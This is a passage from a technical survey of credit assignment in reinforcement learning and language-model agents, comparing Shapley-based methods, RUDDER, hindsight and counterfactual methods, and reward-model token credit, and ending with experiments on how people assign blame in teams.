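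Game theorists have other formulas of this kind, called power indices because many measure the power of voters. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. The leave-one-out index measures the effect of removing one player from the full group. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition rather than to every order. The Owen value divides credit first among groups of players, then within each group. The table applies these formulas to the Redundant run, treating the two lookups as one group for the Owen value.

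| Method | C | A | B | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 1/4 |
| Shapley value, missing steps fail | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Owen value, missing steps fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, missing steps redrawn | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 5/8 |

Naudot and colleagues say the weights in such a formula reflect an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. They also warn against comparing scores across different groupings of the players, because each grouping creates a new game. For example, if a log records the two lookups as a single step, that step's Shapley value is 1/2, but if it records them separately, their values add up to only 1/3.

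### Sharing out responsibility

An event's degree of responsibility depends on the size of the smallest change that would make it critical, not on how many such changes there are. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, mention this as a reason to use the Shapley value instead. Suppose an agent can get a figure from a database or by combining partial figures from three web pages, and succeeds at both. All four lookups have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes critical after one other change. But the database lookup becomes critical if any of the three pages fails, while a page becomes critical only if the database fails. The Shapley value therefore gives the database lookup 3/4 of the credit and each page 1/12.

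*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) defines a game in which a coalition has value 1 if it is responsible for the outcome and 0 if it isn't. Under one of its definitions, a coalition is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome from some point on, with everything else held fixed. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, they could have saved it together but not alone. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Baier and colleagues see a reason to prefer the equal split, since Suzy and Billy did the same thing with the same information.

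That argument suits training, because chance may determine which of two equally good requests gets the first reply. It is less useful for tracing a wrong figure to its source.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish anyway, so each would make almost no difference by holding back. A definition that considers one person at a time blames nobody, even though the group could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of each possible group:

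group blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the group could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and N sets how much the cost of coordinating matters. Suppose the fishermen could have cut the chance of losing the fish from 100% to 20%, at an extra cost of N/4. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen are all alike, the Shapley value gives each 0.006. If they had no common language and couldn't coordinate, the cost would be very high and the blame close to 0.

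This definition allows each agent only one action, so it doesn't apply directly to a run of many steps by one agent. But it accounts for what the agents would have had to give up to do better, which the degree of responsibility leaves out.

### SCAR: dividing the score of a text

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score complete answers. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide this score among pieces of the answer. The pieces are tokens in very short answers, grammatical phrases in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones. To value a set of pieces, SCAR replaces all the others with blank spaces and scores the result with the reward model. During training, the language model receives each piece's share when it finishes that piece. The shares add up to the original score, so each answer's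 total reward and the best policy stay the same.

An answer with 20 pieces has about a million partial versions. Cao and colleagues therefore use Owen values and group the pieces according to the structure of the text. The number of scores needed then grows only with the square of the number of pieces.

In one film review, the model wrote that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a powerful and moving story. SCAR gave "moving" 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, and gave most of the words in "disturbing to sit through" negative credit. An older method divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token. That method can't give negative credit, and here it gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

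Cao and colleagues trained models on three tasks. The table shows the average score that the reward model gave to the trained models' answers.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarizing posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores show that SCAR helps a model earn higher scores from the reward model, but not necessarily that it writes better answers. When other language models compared the outputs, SCAR's summaries were judged better than those of the model trained on end-of-text scores in 61.2% of comparisons, and its responses to instructions in 56.3%. Against the attention-based method, the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%. SCAR needs more computing per training step. For summaries, reward improved more slowly per hour of computing than with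 the attention-based method when SCAR divided the score among tokens, but faster when it divided the score among phrases. That comparison used only one run of each method.

SCAR works only if the reward model can judge incomplete texts sensibly. Cao and colleagues say that SCAR would ideally fill the gaps with new text from the language model and average the scores, but they use blanks as an approximation. They also acknowledge that the method may not suit programs that check only a final answer, as in maths. If the program checks only the last line of a solution, that line gets all the credit, leaving none for the reasoning. The same problem arises when a user looks only at an agent's finished work, so removing one of the agent's steps has to change what the later steps do.

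### Replacing steps in a run

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, simulate what follows when a baseline policy takes over some of the agent's steps. If Y is the return of the actual run and Y(Z) is the return when the baseline chooses the steps in Z, the value of Z is

f(Z) = Y − Y(Z)

The game removes steps from the full run, whereas our earlier calculations added steps to an empty one. Both give the same Shapley values in the Redundant run.

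Li and colleagues want credit to meet four criteria:

1. Causal admissibility: a step that didn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
2. Causal power: a step that did affect it gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. Causal normality: a step gets more credit if the alternatives that would have done worse are more probable under the baseline.
4. Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, a step with a larger effect gets more credit.

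The simulation starts in the same state as the actual run and chooses each action by one of three rules:

- If the step is in Z, the baseline policy chooses the action.
- If the step isn't in Z and the state is the same as in the actual run, the agent repeats its actual action.
- If the step isn't in Z but the state has diverged, the program draws a new action from the agent's policy.

If the state and action are the same as before, the environment gives the same response. Otherwise, the program draws a new one. A simulated run can rejoin the actual run after diverging from it. In the paper's example, the baseline chooses steps 2, 4 and 5 of a five-step run. The simulated run diverges after step 2, happens to return to the actual run's state by step 4, and then diverges again. This can't happen if the agent's state is its whole transcript, because a changed word stays in the transcript.

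Drawing new outcomes after a divergence assumes that luck in one situation is independent of luck in another. Li and colleagues point out that any decision problem of this kind can be described with independent luck, so the assumption doesn't restrict which problems the method can handle. But it does affect what we conclude would have happened in a particular run. If a search engine failed on a task, for example, the simulation doesn't treat a second engine as any more or less likely to have failed too.

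Li and colleagues' proof that their credits meet all four criteria has a gap in the argument for causal power. A step can help in some partial runs and hurt in others, and the two effects can cancel. Suppose an agent always saves its data as "results" and then opens "results", while the baseline always saves and opens "output". The run fails if the baseline takes over just one of these steps, because the names don't match, but succeeds if it takes over both. Each step gets a Shapley value of 0, although each is a but-for cause of the success.

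### Does the credit change what the agent learns?

Policy-gradient training changes a policy's parameters after each run, in an amount proportional to the return. For each action, it uses the direction ∇ log π, which makes that action more probable. Li and colleagues argue that replacing the return with their credits leaves the average update unchanged:

1. By efficiency, the credits add up to Y − Y₁, where Y₁ is the return when the baseline chooses every step.
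2. The simulation draws new actions to calculate Y₁. In any given state, Y₁ is therefore independent of the action that the agent actually took.
3. An action's probabilities always add up to 1, so the policy's average of ∇ log π over all actions is 0. The average of Y₁ × ∇ log π is then also 0, which leaves only the original return.

The paper states the result for an update that multiplies each step's ∇ log π by that step's credit, but the proof is valid for an update that multiplies each step's ∇ log π by the sum of all the credits. These two updates aren't always equal.

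Suppose an agent must get two steps right, with a 50% chance at each, and the baseline is its own policy. If step 1 went well, getting step 2 right raises the return from 0 to 1. In half of the orders, the baseline hasn't yet taken over step 1, so step 2 makes the full difference. In the other half, the baseline has taken over step 1 and fails at it half the time. When it fails, step 2 makes no difference. Getting step 2 right therefore raises its own credit by 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. The other 0.25 goes to step 1, so an update that uses only step 2's own credit is a quarter too small.

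In this example the agent still learns in the right direction, but the proof doesn't guarantee that in general. Adding the credits of later steps, as the researchers' training program does, wouldn't recover the missing quarter, because that quarter went to an earlier step.

### Skill, luck and a combination lock

Li and colleagues test whether their method can separate skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. The reward is 1 or 0, depending on the agent's last action in the skill branch and on a coin toss in the luck branch.

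Suppose an agent that acts at random chooses the skill branch and then the right last action. Both branches have an average return of 1/2, so the choice of branch has an advantage of 0. The return in this run is 1/2 above average, and the Shapley value assigns 3/8 of this to the last action and 1/8 to the choice of branch. The choice of branch gets credit because it let the last action affect the return. But its average credit over all runs in which the agent chose the skill branch is 0, the same as its advantage.

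In the experiment, the researchers trained each method 50 times, using up to 3,000 runs of 100 steps each time. They compared their method with standard training algorithms and with older credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER, which assigns credit from changes in a predicted return, and several that use hindsight. Without noise in the rewards, several of these methods did as well as theirs or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the skill branch's full reward, their method outperformed all the others. It simulated one extra run for each actual run, which doubled the steps per run, but it needed at most a quarter as many runs.

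In another test, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The method learned the right action in all of its training attempts, while two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, learned it in about 58% and 5% of theirs, respectively.

In the 100-step version, the reward in the luck branch comes at the second step. The simulation therefore keeps the original coin toss when it changes the last action, so that action gets no credit. If the toss came after the last action, changing that action would trigger a new toss. With a random agent, the last action would get a credit of 3/16 in a lucky run and −3/16 in an unlucky one, even though it never affects the coin. These errors cancel over many runs, so they needn't mislead training on average, but they make the credits unreliable as an explanation of one run.

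The second benchmark resembles a combination lock. At each of T steps, the agent can either make the correct move, which earns no immediate reward, or take a shortcut that ends the run with about half of the final reward. Each method started with one perfect run in its memory. Only the full method still worked well beyond 10 steps, and all the older methods had collapsed by 15. The full method needed both the Shapley values and a procedure for revisiting the runs with the largest credits.

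Longer locks were harder for the new method too. If a program replaces 24 moves of a 25-step lock with random ones, the chance that all 24 are still correct is about 1 in 17 million. Almost every simulated run therefore misses the final reward, and the estimates become noisier. The method learned from fewer actual runs, but it simulated 16 others for each one, so it didn't save simulation steps overall.

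An exact calculation for a run of 64 steps would cover about 18 quintillion sets of steps, so Li and colleagues sample sets at random and use each simulated run to update the credit of every step. The computation for each sample grows in proportion to the length of the run. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. They tested the method only on small artificial problems and leave video games and simulated robots to future work.

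### The choice of baseline

DoorKey, a small grid world, shows how much the credit depends on the baseline. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Li and colleagues used two different baselines to calculate the credit for a perfect run of 13 steps.

With a baseline that acts at random, all the steps get nearly equal credit, because the agent needed every one of them. Steps after the door opens get somewhat less, since a random agent then has a better chance of reaching the goal. The other baseline takes the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls. It would have made the same moves after the door, so those steps get almost no credit. The rest of the credit is split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door, and the moves in the first room that the baseline wouldn't have made.

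The axioms are satisfied with either baseline. They tell us how to divide the value once we have a game, but not which game to choose. In the Backup run, three reasonable games give three different answers if the baseline fails at every step it takes over:

| Treatment of the encyclopedia | Database lookup (A) | Encyclopedia decision (B) | Calculation (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| We keep it closed | 1/2 | Not a player | 1/2 |
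| The agent always follows its usual routine | 0 | Not a player | 1 |
| The baseline can also take over this decision | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The third game follows Li and colleagues' simulation. The run fails if the baseline takes over either the calculation or both the database lookup and the decision about the encyclopedia. The agent therefore gets credit for the step where it left the encyclopedia closed, because it has a good habit of opening the encyclopedia when the database fails, even though it didn't use that habit in this run.

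A defender of Shapley values can reply that any claim about what a step contributed involves a comparison, which a baseline makes explicit. Someone deciding whether to replace an agent can use the old agent as the baseline, and someone training an agent can use its current policy, as Li and colleagues do. This is a good reply if people choose the baseline for a stated purpose before they see the credits. But any claim to have found the uniquely fair division then holds only within the game that the baseline defines, so two people who accept all the axioms can still disagree about credit if they choose different baselines.

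### Order and time

The Shapley value averages over every order in which steps can join, including those in which the calculation joins before the agent has any figures. The order of joining is only the order in which we restore or replace steps. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the steps still happen in their usual sequence whatever the order of joining, and later steps respond to earlier ones.

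We could instead add the steps only in the order they happened. In the Redundant run, where each step succeeds half the time, the chance of success rises from 0.375 to 0.5 after the database lookup, stays there after the encyclopedia lookup, and rises to 1 after the calculation. The credits are then 1/8, 0 and 1/2, which are the advantages of the three successes. If the agent had opened the encyclopedia first, that lookup would have received the 1/8 and the database lookup would have received nothing.

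The Shapley value gives the two lookups equal credit because it averages over orders. Equal credit is attractive for explaining how well supported the answer was. But once the first lookup had succeeded, the second didn't improve the agent's chances at all. The advantage reflects this difference, which is useful for training, while the Shapley value loses it.

Order matters less when an agent offers several alternatives at once. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan et al., 2026) divides the reward for a list of suggestions, defined as the value of the best one. If three suggestions are worth 5, 4 and 3, their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Leave-one-out would give them 1, 0 and 0, because removing the first lowers the best value only from 5 to 4, and removing either of the others leaves it at 5. The list is worth the same in any order, so averaging over orders does no harm. The paper contrasts this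 with dividing credit among tokens, whose meaning depends on their order.

### Partial runs that would never happen

Computing a Shapley value involves judging some partial runs that no agent would produce, such as one that calculates a population density without a population figure. A judge's verdict on such a run may mean little, just as a reward model may give an odd score to a text full of blanks. The credits then depend partly on how the judge scores incoherent runs.

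Using the agent's own policy as the baseline largely avoids this, because the agent could have taken every action in the simulation. But a step that the agent always takes in a given state then gets no credit, as with redrawing a step in a replay.

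## How do return-decomposition methods divide credit?

Calculating Shapley values requires evaluating versions of a run in which some steps are missing or replaced, whereas return decomposition needs only a record of finished runs and their returns. It splits a run's final return into rewards for individual steps that sum to that return. The best-known method is *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). After each step, a neural network predicts the final return from the run so far, and the step's reward is the change in that prediction.

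Suppose the two lookups and the calculation each go well half the time, and the predictions are perfect. The table shows the Redundant run and a second run in which the database lookup and the calculation fail.

| | At the start | Database lookup (A) | Encyclopedia lookup (B) | Calculation (C) | Polite closing (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant run, predicted return | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
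| Redundant run, credit | | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failed run, predicted return | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed run, credit | | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

As before, the credits in the Redundant run equal the steps' advantages, and whichever lookup comes first gets the 0.125. In the failed run, the encyclopedia lookup gets 0.25 because it made up for the database failure, even though the agent then got the arithmetic wrong.

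The credits in the Redundant run add up to 0.625. The other 0.375 is the return the network predicted before the agent acted. RUDDER adds this amount to the first step's reward, which brings the total to 1. The amount is the same whatever the agent does first, so it doesn't favour any action.

### Return equivalence

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Moving reward from one step to another within a run doesn't change the run's total, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the best. This assumes that training doesn't discount later rewards.

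The guarantee would also hold if we assigned the whole return to the polite closing, so it isn't evidence that a particular split is right. It also doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that training can settle on a worse one.

A good split speeds up learning. RUDDER aims for rewards such that, after any step, the remaining rewards average zero. A trainer can then judge a step by its own reward without waiting for the rest of the run. Changes in a perfect prediction have this property. For example, after the two lookups in the Redundant run, the calculation is equally likely to raise or lower the prediction by 0.5.

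In one test, an agent had to learn to defuse a bomb before running away, but the reward came only at the end. RUDDER learned this faster than standard methods, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. The researchers also added RUDDER to the standard algorithm PPO and tested the combination on 52 Atari games. The combination finished with higher scores than PPO alone in 29 games and lower scores in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the moves that steered the ball.

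### When a forecast changes for other reasons

The change in a prediction combines the effect of the agent's choice with the effect of news that reached the agent just before it chose:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the latest action, and the second is the change in expected return from what happened after the previous action. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finding a contract, and the user then happens to send it, which raises the chance of success to 90%. If the agent's next step is a thank-you message, that message gets a credit of 0.5.

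This needn't mislead training on average, because any other action at that point would have received the same 0.5, but it does make the credits a poor explanation of a single run. RUDDER was among the methods that miscredited steps in Li and colleagues' Skill and Luck test.

A learned predictor can also give credit to something that accompanies success without causing it. Suppose the network can't check the agent's arithmetic, which is right half the time. The agent ends with a confident sentence after 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the runs that end confidently, 75% succeed, so the sentence raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 and receives 0.25 in credit. Correct arithmetic causes the success and also makes the sentence more likely.

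If the trainer counts only each step's own reward, the agent will learn to sound confident. RUDDER partly protects against this by adding a final reward that corrects any remaining prediction error, so a confident sentence after a wrong answer is followed by a correction of −0.75. But the correction helps only if the trainer also counts later rewards, which gives up some of the speed that RUDDER was meant to provide.

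Zhang proves that a record of texts, actions and outcomes, however large, can leave even the sign of a step's effect undetermined. Suppose an agent always succeeds, using tool 1 in half of its runs and tool 2 in the other half, for reasons the record doesn't show. Tool 1 might work in every run and tool 2 only in the runs where the agent picks it, or the reverse might be true. Both cases produce the same record, but the average effect of using tool 1 instead of tool 2 is +1/2 in the first and −1/2 in the second.

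RUDDER's predictor can also give credit too late. The last state of a run often contains everything needed to predict the return, such as the finished answer, so the network can ignore the steps that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem and address it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. They also use a network with memory, so that errors in consecutive predictions tend to cancel. They still list spurious rewards and very long runs among the method's limitations.

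### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how relevant an earlier action was to reaching it. They measure this with the ratio

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x)

Here π is the probability that the policy picks action a in state x, and h is the probability that the agent picked a, given that it later reached state y. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the chance of reaching y after action a, divided by the chance of reaching y under the usual policy. An irrelevant action has a ratio of 1. The method has three steps:

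1. Train a classifier on past runs to guess which action the agent took in a state, given a later state.
2. Divide the classifier's probability for each action by the policy's probability.
3. Subtract 1 and multiply the result by the reward that the agent received in the later state.

Suppose an agent picks between two search engines at random and succeeds 60% of the time with the first and 80% with the second. It used the first engine in 3/7 of its successful runs. The ratio is (3/7) / (1/2) = 6/7, so the first engine gets a credit of −1/7 in every successful run. Since 70% of all runs succeed, its average credit is −0.1, which is its advantage. The second engine gets +1/7 in the same runs, so a single run provides information about both engines, whichever one the agent used.

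The method fails if the later state shows what the agent did, because the classifier then always predicts the action correctly and each earlier step gets credit for everything that followed. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method gives the same updates as REINFORCE, which strengthens each action in proportion to the whole return. The state of a language-model agent is usually its full transcript, so the method normally fails for these agents.

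Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose a version that uses the run's return instead of a later state. Its credit is

(1 − π / h) × return

In one test, only the first choice mattered, and a series of noisy rewards followed. The version based on returns had to learn the distribution of the noise and did no better than a standard method, while the version based on states performed well. In another test, the agent couldn't tell two states apart, and only the version based on returns helped.

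The proof for this second version assumes that every action could have led to every return, which isn't true in our example because wrong arithmetic never leads to success. A run with wrong arithmetic has a return of 0, so the mistake gets a credit of 0, even though its advantage is −0.5 if the agent has already found the population. Meulemans and colleagues report that this version is biased in many tasks, even with exact probabilities.

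### Counterfactual contribution analysis

Meulemans and colleagues' own method, COCOA, asks whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. It keeps the hindsight ratio but replaces the later state with the reward itself, or with learned features of whatever produced the reward:

contribution of a = P(a | state, rewarding outcome) / π(a | state) − 1

All the ways of reaching the same reward now count as one outcome, so details of the transcript no longer matter. If the probabilities are exact and the chosen description of the outcome fully predicts the reward, the average update is correct. The updates become less noisy as the description reveals less additional information about earlier actions, at least in the simplified setting that Meulemans and colleagues analyse.

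One test of COCOA uses a task in which an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and finally needs the key to open a door to a treasure. Because the state shows whether the agent has the key, hindsight credit assignment credits the key for the apples too, and their random values make the treasure's contribution harder to detect. COCOA can learn that the key contributes nothing to the apples. With 100 steps between the key and the door, COCOA learned to pick up the key faster than all the alternatives when each method had to learn its own estimates.

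If one kind of apple is worth as much as the treasure, the version that uses only the size of the reward can't distinguish them and performs noticeably worse. The version with learned features handles this case. But if every state has its own unique reward, the reward identifies the state, and COCOA has the same problem as the method it was meant to fix. It also needs a classifier that stays accurate as the policy changes.

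The next table shows the credits in the Redundant run if the agent gets each of its four steps, including the polite closing, right half the time.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, change in prediction | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hindsight, given the final transcript | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COCOA, given success | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

COCOA's credits aren't shares of the return. With a single yes-or-no verdict, multiplying each credit by the chance of success just before the step gives RUDDER's credit, so the two methods agree on average. COCOA's main strength is separating several rewards within one run. This doesn't help when a user judges only the finished work, because there is only one reward.

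COCOA's "would" also refers to what tends to happen. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the contributions it measures correspond to interventions, and that a full counterfactual would keep outside influences as they were in the actual run. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) partly accounts for these influences by comparing the return with what we would expect given later events, so that an agent isn't blamed for a server failure outside its control. Those events must not reveal the agent's choice, or the comparison would remove part of that choice's effect.

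### Modelling where the reward comes from

Other methods assume that every step has a hidden reward and that these rewards add up to the return. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) learns them from random samples of a run's steps. The paper notes that Christiano and colleagues' model of human preferences has the same additive form.

A sum of per-step rewards fits the Redundant run badly if each reward can depend only on its own step. The closest fit gives each lookup 1/4, the calculation 3/4 and the closing 0, with a constant of −1/4. These credits are the Banzhaf values, and they don't depend on the order of the lookups. But the fit predicts a return of 0.5 for an agent that does the arithmetic correctly without finding the population, when the true return is 0.

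Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, add a causal graph to return decomposition. Their method learns which parts of the state and action affect the hidden reward and which affect the next state, then trains the policy only on the relevant parts. They prove that, under their assumptions, the data determine both the hidden rewards and the graph. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated robot tasks with a single reward at the end. Ignoring irrelevant variables helps with the Ant robot because most of its 111 state variables are unused.

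This graph describes general causation, since it shows which variables affect rewards across all runs. It doesn't identify which of two successful lookups caused a particular answer. When a person judges only the finished answer, a correct model can assign the whole reward to the last step, which is the same problem SCAR has.

### Spreading a reward model's score over an answer

In training with a reward model, the return is usually the score of the complete answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it using the reward model's attention weights:

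token's reward = attention weight × score

The weights are averages from the last attention layer, scaled to add up to 1. The reward model computes them anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, but their proof assumes that the text so far determines the finished answer. This assumption holds if the model always picks its most probable token, which it usually doesn't do in training. Return equivalence gives the same result without this assumption, because the tokens' rewards add up to the original score.

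The attention weights probably don't measure how much each token contributed. By the last layer, a token's position also holds information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it. Cao and colleagues, who developed SCAR, describe attention as a heuristic proxy for importance. The method also can't give positive credit to some tokens and negative credit to others in the same answer, so a good sentence in a bad answer gets a penalty too.

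The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Score spread evenly | Attention-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the score by attention gained 0.77 points over giving a single score at the end, while spreading the score evenly gained 0.66. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model some reward at every token, rather than from finding which tokens deserved it. A language model acting as judge preferred the attention-trained assistant to the one trained on a single final score in 69% of comparisons, but that test didn't include an assistant trained on evenly spread scores.

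Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's idea to the reward model directly. They score the answer after every token and reward the token with the change:

token's reward = score up to this token − score up to the previous token

RED's token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The answer can't affect the prompt's score, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer is best. Unlike attention-based credit, RED can give some tokens positive rewards and others negative ones.

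RED relies on the reward model to score unfinished answers sensibly. RUDDER trains its network to forecast the final return from partial runs, but a reward model is normally trained only on comparisons of complete answers. If an answer begins "Some people believe the Earth is flat" and goes on to refute the claim, a good forecast would hardly change after the first clause. A reward model might score that clause as if the answer ended there, penalizing a reasonable opening and giving the refutation too much credit. The total and the best policy would still be right despite these errors.

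The researchers compared RED with attention-based credit and with ordinary training by PPO, using several base models. These are the average reward-model scores for two of them:

| Task and base model | Whole score at the end | Attention-based credit | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
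| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary training in these tests, although it had done better in its developers' own tests. RED had the highest score in all four rows, but its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged the outputs separately. On questions with LLaMA3, RED's answers beat those of the untrained starting model in 44.5% of comparisons and lost in 31.5%, a margin of 13 points. Ordinary training won 38% and lost 25.5%, a margin of 12.5 points. On summaries with LLaMA3, GPT-4 rated RED no better than ordinary training.

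RED's results were also mixed when a second model scored the harmfulness of answers. With one training algorithm, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%. In another setup, it slightly reduced helpfulness and improved safety.

In a further test, the researchers added random noise to the tokens' rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary training when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens. This is reassuring for users of the method, but it also means that good training results are weak evidence that the individual credits are accurate.

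### Work since 2025

Newer methods have had to work without a reward model's intermediate scores. Zhang describes a shift from training on preferences to training on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These programs don't score partial solutions. Of the 56 methods in Zhang's survey, 31 deal at least partly with agents that take several turns. Zhang warns that scores from critics and language-model judges remain predictions unless someone checks them against interventions or continued runs.

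*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a separate transformer to predict the return and derives each step's credit from its attention. The paper concedes that potential-based shaping, the framework behind Chan and colleagues' proof, offers stronger theoretical guarantees. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives credit only to steps it marks as "bookmarks" and doesn't divide it into fractions. It identifies bookmarks by counting how often events occur, which is exact in small tasks but less general than a learned model.

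Other methods use the prior knowledge encoded in a language model. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses one to describe several aspects of performance, then learns how these relate to the return. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give a language model the record of a run and ask it which earlier events explain each outcome. The model assigns each event a weight, and a program divides the reward in proportion to the weights. If two events have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, they get three-quarters and one-quarter of the reward.

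The researchers tested this on Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools, with a single reward at the end. PPO alone did little better than random play. The new method beat *Latent Reward* at every episode length and scored about twice as high in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The language model can identify that a pickaxe requires wood without seeing thousands of runs, though this advantage would shrink in a task where its background knowledge is weaker.

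The program can also pass an event's share of credit back to the events that explain it, and can repeat this several times without changing the total. But the first event in a chain of causes isn't always a cause of the last, as in the example of the patient with two doctors. In Crafter, Corcoll and colleagues passed credit back only one link, which avoids this risk.

They also wrote several versions of the prompt. In one, inspired by Halpern and Pearl, they tell the model to test whether removing or weakening an event makes the outcome less expected. This is closer to the but-for test than to the Halpern-Pearl definitions, because the model isn't told to change or hold fixed any other events. A model that followed the instruction literally would therefore credit neither lookup in the Redundant run.

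## How do people assign responsibility and reward in experiments?

Psychologists have tested whether formal theories of responsibility predict people's judgments. Most of these experiments concern small teams whose members succeed or fail at separate tasks, because researchers can then specify exactly how the members' results determine whether the team wins or loses.

### Blame in teams

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, asked 83 students about a cooking show in which four chefs each prepare one dish. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one of two starters succeed. This rule is the same as in the Redundant run, but with one more indispensable step added. The two starter chefs are substitutes, because either can make up for the other's failure. A starter chef and the dessert chef are complements, because neither one's success is useful without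 the other's.

The team lost in every case, and the students rated how much each chef was to blame. In a second experiment, 61 other students judged players in a computer game with the same structure. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a player's degree of responsibility is lower when more has to change before the result depends on that player. The table compares this degree with the average blame for one of the two substitutes, who always failed.

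| Who succeeded | Predicted degree | Blame, cooking show (7-point scale) | Blame, computer game (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The player's substitute | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| One indispensable player | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Both indispensable players | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

The player's blame fell when the substitute succeeded, as the model predicts. If people simply divided a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, it would have risen by the same amount whichever teammate succeeded. But the model also predicts more blame for the player when one indispensable teammate succeeds, and neither experiment found a significant change. Blame rose only when the player's own failure made the difference to the outcome.

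A second prediction failed too. When all four players fail, each has a degree of 1/3, but participants blamed the indispensable players more than the substitutes. Zultan and colleagues think this is because there are more ways for an indispensable player to become pivotal, meaning that the result would depend on that player. A starter chef becomes pivotal only if both the main dish and the dessert succeed. The dessert chef becomes pivotal if the main dish and either starter succeed, which gives two paths of two changes each. They kept the formula 1/(N + 1) but combined the paths:

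N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

where each n is the number of changes on one path. For the dessert chef N is now 1, so the degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Similarly, if both lookups and the calculation had failed in the Redundant run, the original formula would give all three a degree of 1/2, while this one raises the calculation to 2/3.

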